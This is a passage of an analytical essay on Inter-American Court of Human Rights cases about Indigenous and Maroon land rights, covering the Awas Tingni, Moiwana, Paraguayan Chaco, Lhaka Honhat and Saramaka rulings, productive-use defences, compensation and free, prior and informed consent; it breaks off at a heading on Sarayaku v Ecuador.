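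Carrying out the orders proved much harder. Gómez Isa's *The Decision by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* describes how Nicaragua adopted a new titling law, but the titling ran years past the deadline while outsiders kept moving onto the land.

The Court left the size and boundaries of the territory to the survey. It neither endorsed the figure of 150,000 hectares nor accepted that the community's needs set the limit. The only limit it named was that the community's ownership must not harm other Indigenous communities' rights. If customary use determines the boundaries, a community of 600 does not lose land because a nation of millions could use it, or because the community's population falls. Neighbouring communities can still reduce its share by proving customary use of the same land, and the Court did not say how to draw the boundary if they disagree. The coordinator of the land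 study testified that most such overlaps could be settled by agreement, with two communities sharing a title or a zone of joint use, though some would remain in conflict.

In a separate opinion, Judge Hernán Salgado Pesantes proposed a different rule for the survey, writing that "the overriding criterion must be proportionality". He meant that the state should title the land that members need to carry on their way of life and pass it on to their descendants. This is closer to Nicaragua's position than anything in the main judgment, since it also measures land by need. But a hunting people needs far more land to keep hunting for generations than to feed its present members. His approach could still leave a community worse off than the majority's would, because officials would judge its needs, as the US Congress did when it declared reservation land "surplus".

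The Court did not address when a state may limit communal property once the boundaries are known. It did not need to, because Nicaragua had claimed the concession area as its own instead of trying to justify a restriction on somebody else's property. The Court also did not decide whether logging on land that clearly belonged to the community required the community's consent. It set out the proportionality test and the rules on consent in later cases.

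### Does the ruling trap communities in tradition?

The Court explained that communal land deserves protection because, for Indigenous communities, land is not merely a matter of "possession and production" but also a spiritual element that they must enjoy to preserve their culture and pass it on. Three judges, including the Court's president, Antônio Cançado Trindade, developed this idea in a joint opinion. They wrote that the community's members belong to their land just as it belongs to them, that the community gives conservation priority over simple exploitation, and that it has a tradition opposed to selling or renting out its natural resources.

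If a community's title rests on its spiritual tie to the forest and its dislike of commerce, a government could argue that the title weakens when members open a sawmill, take jobs in town or convert to another religion. To protect their title, members would have to keep up a way of life, or at least the appearance of one, that nobody demands of other landowners. Native title in Australia already carries this risk under *Mabo*, because it lapses if the group's customs do.

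Awas Tingni itself fits the joint opinion's picture poorly. The Court listed among the proven facts that the community had signed its own contract with a timber company in 1992. Roldán told the Court that the Indigenous communities on Nicaragua's Pacific side were closely tied to the market economy and largely integrated into the national culture. If cultural difference is the foundation of title, their claims are weaker than Awas Tingni's, although their ancestors also lived there before the Spanish arrived.

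Judge Sergio García Ramírez's separate opinion provides a better foundation. He argued that there is no single model for using and enjoying property, and that each people may establish its own according to its culture, interests and aspirations. Protecting only the familiar kind of ownership would deny millions of people a right that their neighbours have. On this view, the state should protect a community's land because the community has a working system of property and the state already protects other people's property. A change in customs would not end the right, just as a farmer who turns a field into a campsite still owns the field. Gómez Isa calls the result of the judgment "a kind of indigenisation of the right to property", which describes García Ramírez's reasoning better than the joint opinion's.

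The Court's rule is also less restrictive than its description of Indigenous life. A community has to show that it possesses the land under its own customs, but the Court did not require those customs to be old-fashioned or uncommercial. It knew about the timber contract and did not count it against the community. The criticism is therefore right about parts of the reasoning but not about the outcome of this case. It remains a reasonable worry about later cases, because governments and judges can quote the reasoning.

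Removing culture altogether would, however, weaken the answer to Nicaragua's argument from need. Members of the community told the Court about Cerro Urus Asang, a hill where they had buried their grandparents, and an anthropologist described cemeteries along the Wawa river that hunters visit on their trips. Such places would count as surplus in a calculation of subsistence needs. García Ramírez's approach can also answer the argument, because property rights do not normally end where need ends. That reply was slightly awkward in Nicaragua, where the land reform law let the state take idle private land as well. But a state that takes land from a recognised owner has to meet the conditions in Article 21, and Nicaragua had not tried to.

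### Moiwana and peoples who were not there first

The ruling was about Indigenous communities, so it was unclear whether a people that had arrived later could rely on it. The Court answered this question in 2005, in a case about Moiwana, a village in eastern Suriname. The villagers were N'djuka, a Maroon people descended from enslaved Africans who had escaped from the plantations into the rainforest. In 1760 the N'djuka signed a treaty with the colonial authorities that established their freedom and their right to stay in their territory. N'djuka clans founded Moiwana only in the late nineteenth century.

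On 29 November 1986, during a civil war, the Surinamese army attacked the village. Soldiers and their collaborators killed at least 39 people, including infants, and burned the houses. The survivors fled, many of them to French Guiana. Suriname accepted the Court's jurisdiction only in 1987, so the judges could not rule on the massacre, only on the continuing failure to investigate the killings properly and the survivors' continuing displacement. The survivors feared another attack. They also believed that they could not live in Moiwana again until they had purified the land and obtained justice for the dead, whose spirits would otherwise torment them.

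Suriname, unlike Nicaragua, had no law recognising collective property, and the village formally belonged to the state because nobody else had a title. The Court nevertheless applied the rule from Awas Tingni. It accepted that the villagers were "not indigenous to the region" but held that they were the legitimate owners because they had lived there in strict accordance with N'djuka custom, they regarded the land as belonging to the whole community, and neighbouring peoples respected their occupation. The ruling also showed that the rule did not depend on a constitutional guarantee like Nicaragua's, since Suriname had none.

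After Moiwana, a people does not have to show that it was there before the colonisers, since about a century of settlement was enough. But the Court had to rely more heavily on culture. An Indigenous people can point to its presence before the state existed, whereas a village founded in the 1890s needs another reason why its untitled land should be treated differently from state land that settlers have farmed for as long. The Court found that reason in the N'djuka's communal customs and their "all-encompassing relationship" with the land. Tribal peoples are therefore in greater danger of having to stay traditional than Awas Tingni was.

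The Court took the same approach to the Saramaka, another Maroon people in Suriname. According to ESCR-Net's *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname*, it held that their resemblance to Indigenous communities gave them the same rights and that possession was enough.

The people of Moiwana had also been away from their land for more than eighteen years when the Court declared that they owned it. Their absence did not end their ownership, because violence had driven them out and the state had done nothing to make their return safe. No one else had acquired the land, so the judges did not have to choose between the villagers and a new owner.

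## Returning land that others now farm: Yakye Axa and Sawhoyamaxa v Paraguay

Cattle ranchers had taken over Indigenous land in the Paraguayan Chaco, a dry plain that covers the west of the country, whereas nobody else had taken over the land at Moiwana. Paraguay sold much of the Chaco to foreign investors in the late nineteenth century, while Indigenous peoples were living there by hunting, fishing and gathering. The estates have changed owners since. In the early 1990s several communities of the Enxet-Lengua people began asking for parts of the land back.

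Two of these claims led to *Case of the Yakye Axa Indigenous Community v. Paraguay* (2005) and *Case of the Sawhoyamaxa Indigenous Community v. Paraguay* (2006). In both, the Inter-American Court had to consider the defence that private owners held registered titles to the land and were farming it productively. Nicaragua did not have this defence against Awas Tingni.

### How a working ranch could block a claim

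The Yakye Axa community left its land in 1986 and moved to an estate with very poor conditions. Many members came back in 1996 but could not enter Loma Verde, the cattle estate that now covered the land, so they camped beside the national road opposite it. In 1999 a ranching company filed a criminal complaint against them, and a judge ordered their huts removed without letting their chosen lawyer take part.

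The community had applied for the land in October 1993 and was still waiting more than eleven years later. Paraguayan officials could give a community state land, buy land from a willing owner, or expropriate land that was not in "rational use", roughly meaning that the owner was not working it productively. An owner could therefore defeat a claim by refusing to sell and showing that the ranch was in rational use. The land reform agency decided in 1998 that Loma Verde was in rational use, and Congress refused to expropriate it for the same reason.

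The Sawhoyamaxa faced the same obstacle. The agency's lawyers accepted that the estate the community wanted was part of its traditional habitat, but concluded that the agency had no "powers to sacrifice an ECONOMIC UNIT". Paraguay told the Court that Congress had also considered productivity, because the country needed all its resources for development.

This resembles the higher-output version of the productive-use argument, but it favoured the owners even more. An owner only had to show that the ranch was in reasonable use, and officials did not compare what it produced with what the community would gain from the land.

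### The four-part test

The lawyers for Yakye Axa asked the Court to rule that ancestral land rights prevail over ordinary private property, because the community's life and identity depended on the land. Paraguay replied that it could not dispossess lawful owners. The Inter-American Court agreed with Paraguay that Article 21 of the American Convention protects private owners as well as communities, and it refused to put either above the other. When the two rights conflict, a state may restrict one of them only if the restriction passes a proportionality review. The Court's version has four conditions:

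1. The law provides for it.
2. It is necessary, which means that it serves an "imperative public interest". Being useful is not enough.
3. It is proportional, so it fits its aim closely and interferes with the right as little as possible.
4. It serves a legitimate goal in a democratic society, and that goal is important enough to clearly outweigh the full enjoyment of the right.

The Court adapted these conditions from its freedom of expression cases, in which a state restricts a speaker. In a land dispute, the state restricts the rancher's property right if it expropriates the ranch and the community's if it refuses. It therefore has to justify a refusal as well as an expropriation.

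Paraguay has a law that allows expropriation, and the Court accepted that preserving cultural identities in a pluralist society can be a legitimate aim for it. Before expropriating part of a cattle estate to return it to an Indigenous community, the government would still have to check whether the owner would sell and whether the community could manage with that part. Fair compensation could then make the owner's loss proportional.

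If the state refused to return the land to keep the estate producing beef, it would have to show that the public has a pressing need for this particular ranch, that no milder measure would meet the need, and that the need clearly outweighs the community's loss. That is much harder to show. The Court told states to take into account that Indigenous land rights involve a community's survival as an organised people, while a rancher's loss is mostly financial. It did not rank the two rights, but the considerations it listed will usually favour the community.

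The Court said it did not rank communal and private property because Article 21 protects both, so states must look at each case. A fixed ranking would also cause practical problems. Always favouring communities would treat a smallholder with nowhere else to go the same as a company with several ranches, while a state could end any claim by selling the land if registered owners always won. But when states decide case by case, neither side can predict the result, and a government that sympathises with the owners has a lot of room to find in their favour.

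The Court held by seven votes to one that Paraguay had violated the community's right to property. Ramón Fogel Pedroso, the judge Paraguay had appointed for the case, dissented.

### What a people keeps when it loses its land

The Sawhoyamaxa numbered 407 people in 83 families when the Court decided their case, and they claimed 14,404 hectares, about 174 hectares a family. Paraguay objected that their claim rested on an anthropologist's report and conflicted with a registered title that had passed from owner to owner for a long time. It said that if they won, the state would be held responsible for the "sins" of the Conquest, and Indigenous peoples could claim the whole country.

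The Inter-American Court responded by drawing four rules from its earlier cases. Two of them restate the ruling for Awas Tingni, that traditional possession counts as full title and entitles a people to have its ownership recognised and registered. The other two cover land that a people has left or lost unwillingly:

- If the land has not lawfully passed to others in good faith, the people still owns it, even without a paper title. The Court had held this for Moiwana.
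- If the land has lawfully passed to innocent third parties, the people is entitled to get it back or to receive other land of equal size and quality. The Court placed Sawhoyamaxa here, which means that it treated the ranch owners as innocent.

Under the exception, good-faith buyers become the lawful owners, and the community has a claim against the state, which must lawfully recover the land from them or find equivalent land. The Court did not say what good faith requires, though. Someone who buys a ranch while a community is living and hunting on it can less plausibly claim ignorance than someone who buys it empty, but the four rules do not distinguish between them.

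Paraguay's fear of claims to the whole country also seems exaggerated under these rules. A community has to identify particular land that it traditionally used, and the state can meet a valid claim with other land if it has good reasons for not returning the original. Paraguay's own law had allowed communities to claim privately owned land since 1981, so the Court did not impose the idea from outside.

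### How long a claim lasts

The Court held that the right to recover land lasts as long as the people's relationship with it does. That relationship can include settlements, occasional crops, seasonal hunting or gathering, and spiritual or ceremonial ties.

The relationship with the land must also be possible. If a community rarely or never uses the land because of obstacles beyond its control, such as violence or threats, the right survives until those obstacles disappear. The Sawhoyamaxa still carried out some traditional activities on the estates, and their representatives said they went in secretly, in fear of assault. Their leader, Carlos Marecos, said many of their ancestors were buried there. The Court concluded that the claim had not lapsed.

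Under this rule, unlike the one in *Mabo*, a taker cannot weaken the claim by keeping the community out. But communities that have adapted to losing their land could still lose their claim. If most members have moved to a city and stopped visiting the land, a court would have to decide whether losing it drove them away or they chose to leave, and after three generations both may be partly true.

The lack of a time limit is a serious disadvantage for buyers. Many legal systems bar old claims to land after a fixed period so that people can rely on the land register. A Chaco rancher could check every entry in the register and find no sign of a claim that depends on where people hunt and bury their dead.

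### Paraguay's three defences

Paraguay argued that the land had long been registered as private property, that its owners were using it productively, and that an investment treaty with Germany protected the owner. The Court rejected all three defences.

The Court held that another person's ownership of the land is not in itself an "objective and reasoned" ground for refusing a claim. If it were, a community could recover land only when the current owner was willing to sell, and its right would mean very little.

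The treaty defence was weak on the facts, because Paraguay never gave the Court a copy of the treaty and itself said that the treaty allowed expropriation for a public purpose. The Court added that states must apply commercial treaties consistently with the American Convention, so a government cannot use its promises to foreign investors to avoid its human rights duties.

The Court's clearest rejection of the productive-use argument in these cases is in paragraph 139. It understood Paraguay to be saying that Indigenous communities cannot, "under any circumstances", claim traditional land that is fully productive. The Court found this insufficient because Paraguay considered Indigenous claims "exclusively" in terms of output and farming law and ignored what is distinctive about these peoples.

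The Court therefore rejected productivity as a complete bar to restitution, but did not hold that it is irrelevant. It applied the same reasoning as it had to private ownership, and later repeated that reasonable use of the land does not "in itself" prevent restitution. A government can still raise a farm's output in the four-part test, where it is weighed against the community's interests.

For example, if the land were an irrigated valley that grew most of a region's food, the government could argue that keeping it in production served an imperative public interest, and that the community should receive other land. It would need evidence that the food could not come from elsewhere and that returning part of the valley would not work. A ranch that earns its owner a good living and adds a little to the country's beef exports would almost certainly fail the test. The Court has not had to decide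 where the line falls between these cases, because Paraguay relied only on the land's productivity.

### The owners' side, and who decides

The Court rejected Paraguay's defences but did not declare that the Sawhoyamaxa should have the estates. In paragraph 136 it said it could not decide whether the community's property rights or the private owners' prevailed, because only Paraguay's own authorities could settle a dispute between private parties.

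The Court's decision not to award the land directly was fair to the owners, who were not parties to the case and had nobody to speak for them except a government whose interests might differ from theirs.

Paraguay had still violated the community's rights, because it had neither returned the land nor provided an acceptable substitute, and it lacked procedures for weighing the claim properly. The Court gave it three years to transfer either the traditional lands or alternative ones. Paraguay had to consider buying the estates or, subject to the four-part test, expropriating them.

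The owners have a reasonable case. They or their predecessors bought land that the state treated as open to private ownership and put money and work into it, and they did not commit the original wrong. The Court dealt with this mainly through compensation. In Yakye Axa it held that restricting a private owner's right could be proportional if the state pays fair compensation, and it ordered Paraguay to set up a fund within a year to buy land or compensate its owners. An owner who refuses to sell may still lose the ranch, as with any compulsory purchase.

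Compensation also puts the cost on the state instead of the current landholders. That seems right, since the state sold land that people were living on. It is less satisfactory if payment is late or too low, and money does not replace a place where a family has lived for decades. Paying compensation can also be a burden for a poor country, and Paraguay complained about its limited resources.

The weakness of the Court's approach is that it left the decision to institutions that had already refused to return the land. Congress could refuse again and call its refusal proportionate. It did expropriate land for the Sawhoyamaxa, but only in 2014, five years after the deadline.

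### When substitute land is good enough

If a state cannot return land for objective reasons, Convention 169 requires it to provide land of at least equal quality and legal status, or money if the community prefers it. The Court held in Yakye Axa that the state must reach a consensus with the community on the land or money, through the community's own ways of making decisions.

Paraguay said it had offered the Yakye Axa 25,000 hectares elsewhere, more than the 18,189 they wanted. It said their leaders had accepted and then changed their minds the next day, which it blamed on their lawyers. Esteban López, a witness from the community, said officials had arrived with a document and tried to rush an agreement without consulting people properly. The Court found that the two sides had reached no agreement, so the offer did not settle the claim.

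A community thus has a say over which substitute it receives, but it does not decide alone whether the original land can be returned. A community that rejected every offer could cause a deadlock, and Paraguay accused the Yakye Axa's representatives of this kind of intransigence.

In *Case of the Xákmok Kásek Indigenous Community v. Paraguay* (2010), the community claimed 10,700 hectares in and around the Salazar Ranch, where many of its members had worked. They could not grow crops or keep livestock there, and the owner later banned hunting and hired guards. In 2008 they moved to 1,500 hectares that neighbouring Indigenous communities had given up for them. That was about 23 hectares for each of the 66 families, while Paraguayan law entitled each family to at least 100.

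In the same year the president declared a large part of the ranch a private nature reserve for five years, including about 4,175 hectares of the claim. The law on reserves prevented expropriation during that time and prohibited hunting, fishing and gathering. Nobody had consulted the community, and the environment ministry's lawyers later concluded that the declaration should be annulled. The Court treated the reserve as an obstacle beyond their control, so the ban on traditional activities could not weaken the community's claim.

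Paraguay argued that the community's ancestors were nomads who had passed through the ranch "by chance". It said the community therefore had no right to ranchland that was "being profitably exploited", and that other land in the same vast region would do just as well. The Court looked instead at where people had camped, hunted and buried their dead, and at the names the community used for lakes, woods and fishing places. The state's own expert confirmed that the land was traditional. The Court accepted that the community's territory was smaller than the 175,000 hectares associated with its wider ethnic groups, and found that the 10,700 hectares were the most suitable part for the community to settle.

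Paraguay submitted a list of properties for sale as a substitute. The Inter-American Court held that it is not enough for other properties to be available. The state's expert had testified that a study would first have to determine whether the land was suitable for the community, and Paraguay had not done such a study. The community had complained that earlier offers were of poor quality, and officials had never investigated.

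This makes the community less likely to be to blame for the deadlock than Paraguay suggested. Both sides had also been more flexible than the state's argument implied. The owners had offered several other parcels, and in 1996 the community had offered to exchange part of its claim for different land nearby. A government that commissioned a proper study and then offered land of equal size and quality could argue much more strongly that a refusal was unreasonable, although the Court has not ruled that the government could then make the community accept the land.

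### The deaths beside the road

While officials passed the files back and forth, members of both roadside communities were dying. Pablo Balmaceda, a doctor, told the Court that the Yakye Axa children had parasites and anaemia, and that their discoloured hair and swollen stomachs showed a severe lack of protein. The families had no clean water or toilets, and nowhere to farm or hunt.

Paraguay replied that the families had chosen to camp there as a protest, that public hospitals were free, and that it had sent food and offered to move them. The Court acknowledged the aid and accepted that the state had not forced anyone to the roadside. But it held that the right to life includes access to the conditions of a decent existence and that a state must take special measures for people at risk. By failing to return the land, Paraguay had cut the community off from its food, water and traditional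 medicine, and the aid had not made up for this. All eight judges found that Paraguay had violated the right to life.

The Court held, by five votes to three, that there was not enough evidence to establish what had caused sixteen deaths in the community.

The evidence was stronger in Sawhoyamaxa. The Court held that a state is responsible for a death if it knew, or should have known, of an immediate and certain risk and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Paraguay had known since April 1997, when an anthropologist reported that children were dying of easily curable illnesses such as diarrhoea. The president declared an emergency in June 1999, but over the next six years the state delivered food only ten times and medicine twice.

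The Court held Paraguay responsible for the deaths of nineteen people, eighteen of them children. Most died of illnesses that are cheap to prevent or treat, including tetanus, pneumonia and dehydration. Two brothers, Eduardo and Eulalio Cáceres, had pneumonia, and their mother could not afford the medicine. Eduardo died in hospital. The staff then discharged Eulalio because his mother could not pay, and he died six days later.

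Eighteen of the nineteen had no official documents, and Paraguay used this to argue that nobody had proved they existed. The Court refused to let the state benefit from its own failure to register them. But it did not hold Paraguay responsible for deaths from accidents or an alleged killing, the death of a child with a blood disorder, or the deaths of three older people.

These findings matter for the productivity defence because they show what had to be weighed against the ranches' output. Paraguay denied any connection between the land and the deaths. It was right that prompt medical care could have saved many of the children even without the land, but the community had also lost its main source of food. The Court also separated the duty to return land from the duty to meet the communities' basic needs. Paraguay had to supply water, food and medical care for as long as the communities were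 landless, even if it lawfully left a ranch with its owner.

### A harder case: poor settlers in Lhaka Honhat

A cattle company can use compensation to buy another ranch, but compensation is a much less complete remedy when the other users are poor families who live off the land. The Court faced that situation in *Indigenous Communities of the Lhaka Honhat Association (Our Land) v. Argentina* (2020), a case about 132 Indigenous communities in the northern province of Salta.

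The communities have more than 10,000 members and had been seeking title since 1984, according to ESCR-Net's *Indigenous Community Members Lhaka Honhat Our Land Association vs Argentina* (2020). They shared the land with Creole families, non-Indigenous peasants who raise cattle. A case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Indigenous Communities of the Lhaka Honhat (Our Land) Association v. Argentina* (2021), traces the Indigenous presence to at least 1629 and notes that some of the Creole settlers were themselves vulnerable. The settlers' cattle, fences and illegal logging had damaged the forest and reduced the communities' access to food and water.

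The Court ordered Argentina to give the communities a single title to 400,000 hectares, about 40 hectares a person, without internal subdivisions, and to remove the settlers and their cattle from that land. The communities had already agreed to leave the rest of the area, more than 240,000 hectares, to the Creole families. The Court also told Argentina to seek the settlers' voluntary relocation, help them obtain productive land elsewhere, and try to avoid forced evictions.

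The settlers' need therefore affected how the communities got their land back, but did not defeat the communities' claim. The justification is that cattle can graze on other land, while the communities' culture and food depend on this territory. This is persuasive as long as the settlers receive land they can live on. Some of them had also been there for generations and would lose more than money by moving.

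The judges agreed on who should have the land. They split three to three, with the president casting the deciding vote, over whether the Court could rule directly on rights to a healthy environment, food, water and cultural identity. The dissenters thought that doing so went beyond what states had agreed to.

Salta had enough land for both groups, so the Court did not have to decide what happens when there is not enough. The greater-welfare version of the productive-use argument is strongest in that situation, as in Waldron's story of the single waterhole. The four-part test would let a state consider the need for land, but the state would first have to show that it could not meet that need from anyone else's land, including the large private estates that its own laws protect.

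## Consultation, consent and benefit-sharing before a project begins

By the time the Paraguayan communities reached the Inter-American Court, ranchers had held their land for decades, and returning it meant taking it from somebody else. A community that still has its land is easier to protect, because the government can ask it before approving a mine, a dam or an oil well. International law requires governments to ask, but it is much less clear about what they may do if the community refuses.

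### What the four words mean

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by experts who advise the UN Human Rights Council, sets out what each word involves. Suppose that a company wants to open a quarry on a community's land:

- Free: nobody threatens, bribes or tricks people into agreeing, or makes the services they already receive depend on their answer. The community chooses its own representatives, helps to design the consultation and can leave it.
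- Prior: talks begin while the quarry is still an idea, before anyone has fixed its site and size. The community then has enough time to discuss it in its own way.
- Informed: the community learns, in a language it understands, how big the quarry would be, what harm it could do, whether the damage is reversible and what payment is on offer. It may also need money for its own advisers.
- Consent: the community explicitly agrees, usually in writing and through its own institutions. Silence is not enough. The Nicaraguan court that found tacit consent in Awas Tingni's failure to object within thirty days would have failed this test.

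The right to consent belongs to the people as a whole, so a company cannot obtain consent from members one by one. But it can be hard to know who speaks for the whole, because colonial governments weakened many traditional institutions and some communities are now scattered. The Expert Mechanism wants each people to choose representatives by its own customs, but it also wants women and young people to have a voice. These demands conflict where custom leaves decisions to older men. The study adds that consent must meet international human rights standards, so custom does not automatically take precedence.

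The Expert Mechanism also treats consent as something a community gives in stages, so agreeing to test drilling does not mean agreeing to the mine. Companies can fairly object that few would invest in a mine if the community could reopen the whole agreement every year. The study's solution is for the two sides to agree in advance when they will review the terms, which gives a company reasonable security if the agreement is clear.

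### Which decisions need consent

Convention 169 and the UN Declaration both require a community's consent for some decisions, but for others they require a state only to try to get it.

| Decision | Convention 169 | UN Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| New laws and official measures | Consult to seek agreement (Article 6) | Consult to seek consent (Article 19) |
| Mines and other resource projects | Consult before exploration or extraction (Article 15) | Consult to seek consent before approval (Article 32) |
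| Moving a people off its land | Obtain consent, or follow a legal procedure if that fails (Article 16) | Obtain consent (Article 10) |
| Storing hazardous materials | No specific rule | Obtain consent (Article 29) |

Under Convention 169, a government that wants to license a mine must first consult the people affected to find out whether the mine would harm their interests, and how much. Article 6 requires the government to aim for "agreement or consent" in these talks, though it may still issue the licence if the talks fail.

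Under Article 16 of the convention, a people can delay its relocation and argue against it, but cannot prevent it by refusing consent. The article allows relocation only as an exceptional measure and only with free and informed consent. If that consent "cannot be obtained", however, the government may go ahead under procedures in national law that give the people a chance to be represented, with a public inquiry "where appropriate".

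The UN Declaration has no such exception. Article 10 prohibits relocation without consent, and Article 29 has a similar rule for hazardous materials. For laws and for projects such as mines, states must consult "in order to obtain" consent. The Declaration was drafted over many years, so the difference in wording is probably deliberate. The most natural reading is that a mine does not always need the community's consent.

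Consent still matters under the Declaration when a project goes ahead without it. The right to redress in Article 28 also covers land that others have "used or damaged" without consent, with no exception for states that consulted first. A government that holds talks, fails to get consent and approves a mine anyway would therefore owe compensation. If the project floods a village, Article 10 also applies, because the villagers would have to move.

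### Logging on Saramaka land

In *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court went further than either text. The Saramaka are a Maroon people living along the upper Suriname River. Their clans hold the land, and a clan cannot sell its part if the others object. Surinamese law, however, treated the land as the state's and gave the Saramaka only a privilege to use it. A 1982 decree told officials to respect their villages and farm plots unless this was contrary to the general interest, which it defined to include any project in an approved development plan. Government approval of a project was therefore enough to override this protection, which is the productive-use argument in its simplest form.

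Between 1997 and 2004, Suriname issued at least four logging concessions and several small-scale gold mining concessions on Saramaka territory. A district commissioner testified that officials consulted communities only where there were sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots, and that nobody had reported any in the logging areas. But an expert's map prepared for the case showed that the Saramaka hunted, fished and gathered forest products across these areas.

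Logging companies' badly built bridges blocked creeks and turned parts of the forest into swamp, so people lost drinking water, fish and farmland. Robert Goodland, an expert who visited the concessions, called the companies' work "among the worst planned, most damaging and wasteful logging possible". The companies took a considerable quantity of valuable timber, and the Saramaka received nothing.

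A Saramaka leader told the Court that his people owned everything from the treetops to the deepest ground. Suriname replied that all natural resources belonged to the state, and that the Saramaka could at most claim what they used for subsistence, religion and culture. The Court held that the Saramaka own the resources they have traditionally used and need for the survival of their way of life. These included timber, which they had long used for building and sold. One captain had applied for a logging concession because a new law had made this the only way to keep selling wood.

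The Saramaka had not traditionally used gold, but the Court held that Suriname still had to consult them about gold mining because mines would damage the waterways they depended on. A community can therefore have a right to be consulted about minerals it does not own, which matters a great deal in countries where the state owns whatever is underground.

### The limit on what a state may impose

Almost any extraction affects some resource that the Saramaka need. The Court refused to read the right to property as a ban on all concessions, because that would have made the right absolute. It applied the four-part test from the Paraguayan cases and added the condition that the restriction must not deny the Saramaka's "survival as a tribal people".

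This condition rules out some losses whatever the public benefit. For example, Suriname's government could not justify destroying the Saramaka's way of life by pointing to how much a gold mine would earn for the country.

In August 2008, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights answered Suriname's questions in a second judgment. The state had warned that an unbalanced interpretation could obstruct its development, and asked how much impact was acceptable. The Saramaka's lawyers accused the state of reading "survival" as if a project only had to avoid killing anyone. The Court confirmed that the word meant social, cultural and economic survival. But it gave no figure for acceptable damage, because the acceptable level may differ from case to case.

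That leaves a lot to judgment. A people can usually survive the loss of one creek or one stretch of forest, so the condition alone would allow a series of projects that each did tolerable harm. The Court addressed this danger with three safeguards that apply even to small concessions.

### Participation, benefits and impact assessment

Before it issues any concession on Saramaka territory, Suriname must:

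1. ensure that the Saramaka take an effective part in the decision, in line with their own customs;
2. guarantee them a reasonable share of the benefits;
3. have independent and competent experts assess the environmental and social impact, under state supervision.

To meet the first safeguard, the state must consult in good faith and with the aim of reaching agreement. It must begin early in planning, rather than waiting until it needs the community's approval, and explain the risks, including risks to health.

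The Court based benefit-sharing on the American Convention's guarantee of just compensation. It reasoned that people can be deprived of property without losing title to it, for example when loggers make a forest useless for hunting. Compensation for such a loss includes a reasonable share of what the project earns.

Benefit-sharing is better for a community than compensation at market prices, because a hunting ground may have almost no market price. It also prevents the company and the state from keeping all the gain from a more productive use. But the Court set no percentage, so a government could call a very small share reasonable.

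Suriname worried about which Saramaka should benefit, since people living near a concession might resent sharing the money and others might resent being left out. In a later case, the Inter-American Court described the rule as letting the community decide, by its own customs, who receives the benefits. This keeps the government from choosing favourites, though community members may still quarrel over who should benefit.

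Under the 2008 judgment, the experts must finish the impact assessment before the state grants the concession, follow international standards and respect the people's culture. They must also assess the combined effect of existing and planned projects. Otherwise a government could find each of ten logging areas harmless, approve them one at a time, and leave no usable forest. The Saramaka had already lost land before the logging began, when a hydroelectric dam flooded part of their territory in the 1960s and displaced many of them.

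### When consultation is not enough

For large-scale projects with a major impact, the Court held that Suriname must also obtain the Saramaka's free, prior and informed consent. No treaty text required this for mines or logging. The Court relied mostly on UN experts, including a special rapporteur who had called consent "essential" for major development projects and a UN committee that had told Ecuador that consulting communities about mineral extraction was not enough. It also used Suriname's own argument that the level of consultation should depend on the rights at stake.

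This basis is fairly thin, since expert recommendations do not bind states, but the conclusion still follows quite well from the rest of the judgment. The Court wanted to protect a people's survival on its land, and officials are most likely to misjudge the danger when a project is very large. The rapporteur had pointed out that the authorities promoting such projects often do not foresee the resulting social changes.

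It is harder to tell which projects are large enough, because the Court described them in three ways:

- projects that "would have a major impact" within the territory;
- projects that "may have a profound impact" on property rights over "a large part" of it;
- projects that "could affect the integrity" of the people's lands and resources, the wording of 2008.

A large open-pit mine that covers two per cent of the territory and pollutes one important river would probably need consent under the first and third descriptions, but perhaps not under the second. A government would naturally choose the second description, while a community would choose the third.

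The Court did not have to choose, because Suriname had not met even the basic duty to consult, and no large-scale mining had taken place. Its 2007 orders required Suriname to recognise, "when necessary", the Saramaka's right "to give or withhold" consent, which implies that a refusal should have consequences. Suriname has carried out little of the judgment, so the rule has not really been tested on Saramaka land either.

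### The dispute over a veto

In 2007, Australia, Canada and New Zealand feared a community veto. In the strict sense, such a veto would mean that a community's refusal ends the project, whatever the state's reasons for wanting it.

Supporters of a right to refuse usually start from self-determination, a people's right to decide its own future. A people that can only comment on plans for its land has little control over that future. Supporters can also argue from property, because an ordinary landowner can turn a quarry company away. The most practical argument is about bargaining. If the government can approve a project without the people's consent, the company has little reason to change its plans or offer a fair share of the profits.

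Many governments instead treat consent as the aim of consultation, which a state should seek but can proceed without. The provisions on mining in both Convention 169 and the Declaration support this view. Governments can also point out that an ordinary landowner cannot veto a compulsory purchase for a motorway, that minerals often belong to the state on behalf of all citizens, and that a veto could let a community of a few hundred block a reservoir that a city of millions needs. The reservoir example is the best argument against an absolute veto, but most disputes are about mines, oil and timber, where the public usually gains money that it could get elsewhere.

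James Anaya, the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights from 2008 to 2014, tried to move the discussion away from the word "veto". In *Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples* (2009), he described consultations as negotiations, held before the state decides, towards an arrangement that both sides accept. In 2013 the news agency IPS quoted him as regretting the belief that consent is about "who wins".

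The Expert Mechanism's 2018 study, which draws heavily on Anaya's reports, scales the duty to a project's impact, from consultation when a project barely affects a people to consent when it is likely to have a significant, direct impact on the people's life or land. To judge the impact, the experts would start from the people's own view of the harm and consider how long the effects last and what the people has already lost. The UN Human Rights Committee has linked consent to impact in a similar way. Colombia's Constitutional Court makes consent mandatory in a shorter list of cases, when a project would displace a people, store toxic waste on its land or put its existence at risk.

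A scale like this does not settle what happens when a people refuses a project at the top of it. The study says that arguments about a veto mostly undermine the idea of consent, which is a little evasive, because a community facing a mine needs to know whether its refusal will stop it. A few pages later, however, the study says that a state that goes ahead after a refusal enters a "legal grey area" and must prove that its decision meets the conditions in Article 46 of the Declaration, which the study reads as requiring any limit on rights to serve the human rights of society as a whole. It quotes Anaya's view that there is no valid public objective in "mere commercial purpose, private gains or revenue-raising objective".

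That would exclude the higher-output version of the productive-use argument, because extra revenue could never justify overriding a refusal. The greater-welfare version would still hold when the need is urgent. A government might override a refusal if a city had no other source of drinking water, but not to increase gold exports. Canadian courts apply a related test but accept a wider range of objectives.

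This position seems the most defensible because it gives a community real bargaining power without letting it block a project that other people need in order to survive. But someone has to decide how serious the impact is, and a ministry that wants a mine has an incentive to understate the impact or split the project into smaller permits. Outside assessors could prevent this if they really are independent.

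Taken literally, the Saramaka judgment is stricter on states than the Expert Mechanism, because it has no exception for urgent public needs once a project is large enough to require consent. The Court may not have meant this, since it also stressed in the judgment that property rights are not absolute.

### Who must consult: Sarayaku v Ecuador

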